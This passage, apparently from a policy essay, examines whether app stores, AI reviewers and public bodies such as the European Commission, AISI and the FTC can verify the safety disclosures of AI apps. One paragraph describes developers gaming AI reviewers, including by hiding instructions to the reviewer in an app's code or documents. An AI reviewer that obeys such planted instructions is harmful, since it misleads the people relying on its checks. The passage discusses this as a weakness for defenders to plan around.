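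Thayer's main argument is that almost every mobile app passes through Apple or Google. The two companies already ask for birth dates, keep payment cards on file and can read digital identity cards, so they could check a person's age once instead of every app checking it again. He compares them to convenience stores, because the law requires the store, rather than the manufacturer, to ask for identification when somebody buys cigarettes.

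The store would then send each app a signal indicating whether the user is an adult or a child. Under the act, a developer that receives the signal has "actual knowledge" of the user's age and can no longer claim not to know it.

The argument works for age checks but applies poorly to safety disclosures. The shop in Thayer's comparison asks how old the buyer is but doesn't measure the tar in the cigarettes. Similarly, a store holds information about its own customers, but the developer holds most of the information about the product that a safety disclosure describes.

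The act reflects this difference. It makes stores display age ratings, but Thayer explains that the rating "ultimately comes from the developer". So even this law, designed to make stores responsible, relies on developers to describe their own products.

In July the US Supreme Court declined to block Texas from enforcing its age verification law, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026). In August a federal appeals court was still considering the case, and *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* (Sellers, 2026) reported that the outcome would depend on how the law defines an app store.

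Michael Veale and Sonia Livingstone doubt that stores are ready for such a role. Veale is the professor of technology law who studied model hubs with Gorwa, and Livingstone studies children and the internet at the London School of Economics. Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed both for *The Drive For Age Assurance Is Turning App Stores Into Childhood Regulators*.

Veale accepts that stores have long acted as informal regulators, but says that a reviewer's "pay cheque depends on getting apps in the door and keeping developers happy". He cites figures that put Apple's reviews at about 13 minutes per app. According to evidence from a 2023 court case, staff in Vietnam reviewing apps for Samsung's store took six minutes on average, and Veale says they usually don't open the app. Livingstone calls the stores' checks "quite extraordinarily lax". She also says companies keep passing age checks to one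 another, because each fears the liability and doesn't want to annoy users at sign-up.

These critics object to how stores review apps today, and Veale thinks stores could adapt if they changed fundamentally. He also agrees with part of Thayer's case, because he expects a confusing mixture of tools if every app has to verify ages separately. Outsiders easily found "nudify" apps, which supports the critics' view of how stores perform now but also suggests that stores could improve quickly.

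So stores have the power to enforce a rule, as Thayer argues, but Veale and Livingstone are right that this doesn't make them good at finding out whether a disclosure is true. A law that relied on stores to enforce rules and verify disclosures would need to change what they gain by checking.

### Cheaper checks with AI reviewers

If reviewers have only 13 minutes, AI could do much of the reading for them. Mamirov and colleagues paid six cents per model to have documentation graded. At that rate, Apple could have had software read the documents for all its 2025 submissions for roughly $550,000. AI systems can also search code for undeclared data collection, tap through an app's screens and write new test prompts.

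The savings make it harder for a large store to claim it lacks the staff to check disclosures. AI reviewers could change many entries in the first table from "checkable" to "checked now".

Faster reading with AI would not change the entries marked "out of reach", because gatekeepers would still need a developer's permission to see its servers or training records. If a developer opened its records, AI could make them much faster to read.

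Handling the results would also cost money. At the rate in the worked example, Apple's submissions in 2025 would have produced 1.4 million flags. Developers would dispute some of them, as four of the ten who answered Xiong and colleagues did. Apple could let another AI system settle those disputes, but it would then be rejecting products without any person having looked at the evidence.

Developers will use AI too. They can generate a complete and plausible model card in seconds, or run their own copy of the AI reviewer and revise the disclosure until it passes. Some may hide instructions to the reviewer in an app's code or documents. These tricks work best against document checks, because a well-written card doesn't change how the model answers a harmful request. A gatekeeper should therefore use much of what it saves by automating document review to run more behavioural tests.

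### Public bodies as verifiers

Some public bodies can demand the information that gatekeepers lack. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Articles 91 and 92, it can ask a provider for documents and for access to the model, including source code. That could make it possible to check some process claims for the first time, such as what a developer says it filtered out of the training data.

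The Commission's powers, however, cover the general-purpose models underneath many chatbots and companion apps, but not the filters and instructions that each app developer adds. The Commission can also examine only a small number of models in depth, though this matters less because thousands of apps may depend on the same few models, just as they depend on the same SDKs.

Government testers such as Britain's AISI have the most technical skill, at least in areas such as hacking. But they choose tests to answer their own questions about danger, and those tests may not check what the developer disclosed. They also usually need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

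Consumer protection agencies come closest to checking whether a statement is true, because they investigate companies that mislead customers. They can also compel a company to produce its records. A lawsuit by New York's attorney general exposed Gratis Internet after TRUSTe had cleared it. But agencies are slow. The FTC settled with TRUSTe eight years after the first of the missing reviews.

Each of these bodies could establish the facts and leave a gatekeeper to act on them. If the Commission found that a model's published refusal rate was false, it could publish the finding in machine-readable form, with the model's name and version. Without repeating the test, app stores could then ask which apps use the model, cloud marketplaces could correct its listing, and Hugging Face could compare weights to find copies under other names.

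A precise official notice would also remove the advantage of not looking, because a gatekeeper that had received it could hardly claim not to know. Thayer's age signal likewise makes it hard for developers to claim they don't know a user's age. Part of the process for official notices already exists in the DSA's random checks of official databases.

Apple removed unlicensed chatbot apps in China in one day, which shows how fast this can work. China's permits are open to misuse, so to guard against that here, developers would need a quick appeal and the public body would have to publish its test results along with the verdict. A developer could then challenge a measured refusal rate by rerunning the test, whereas it can do little when officials decline to issue a permit.
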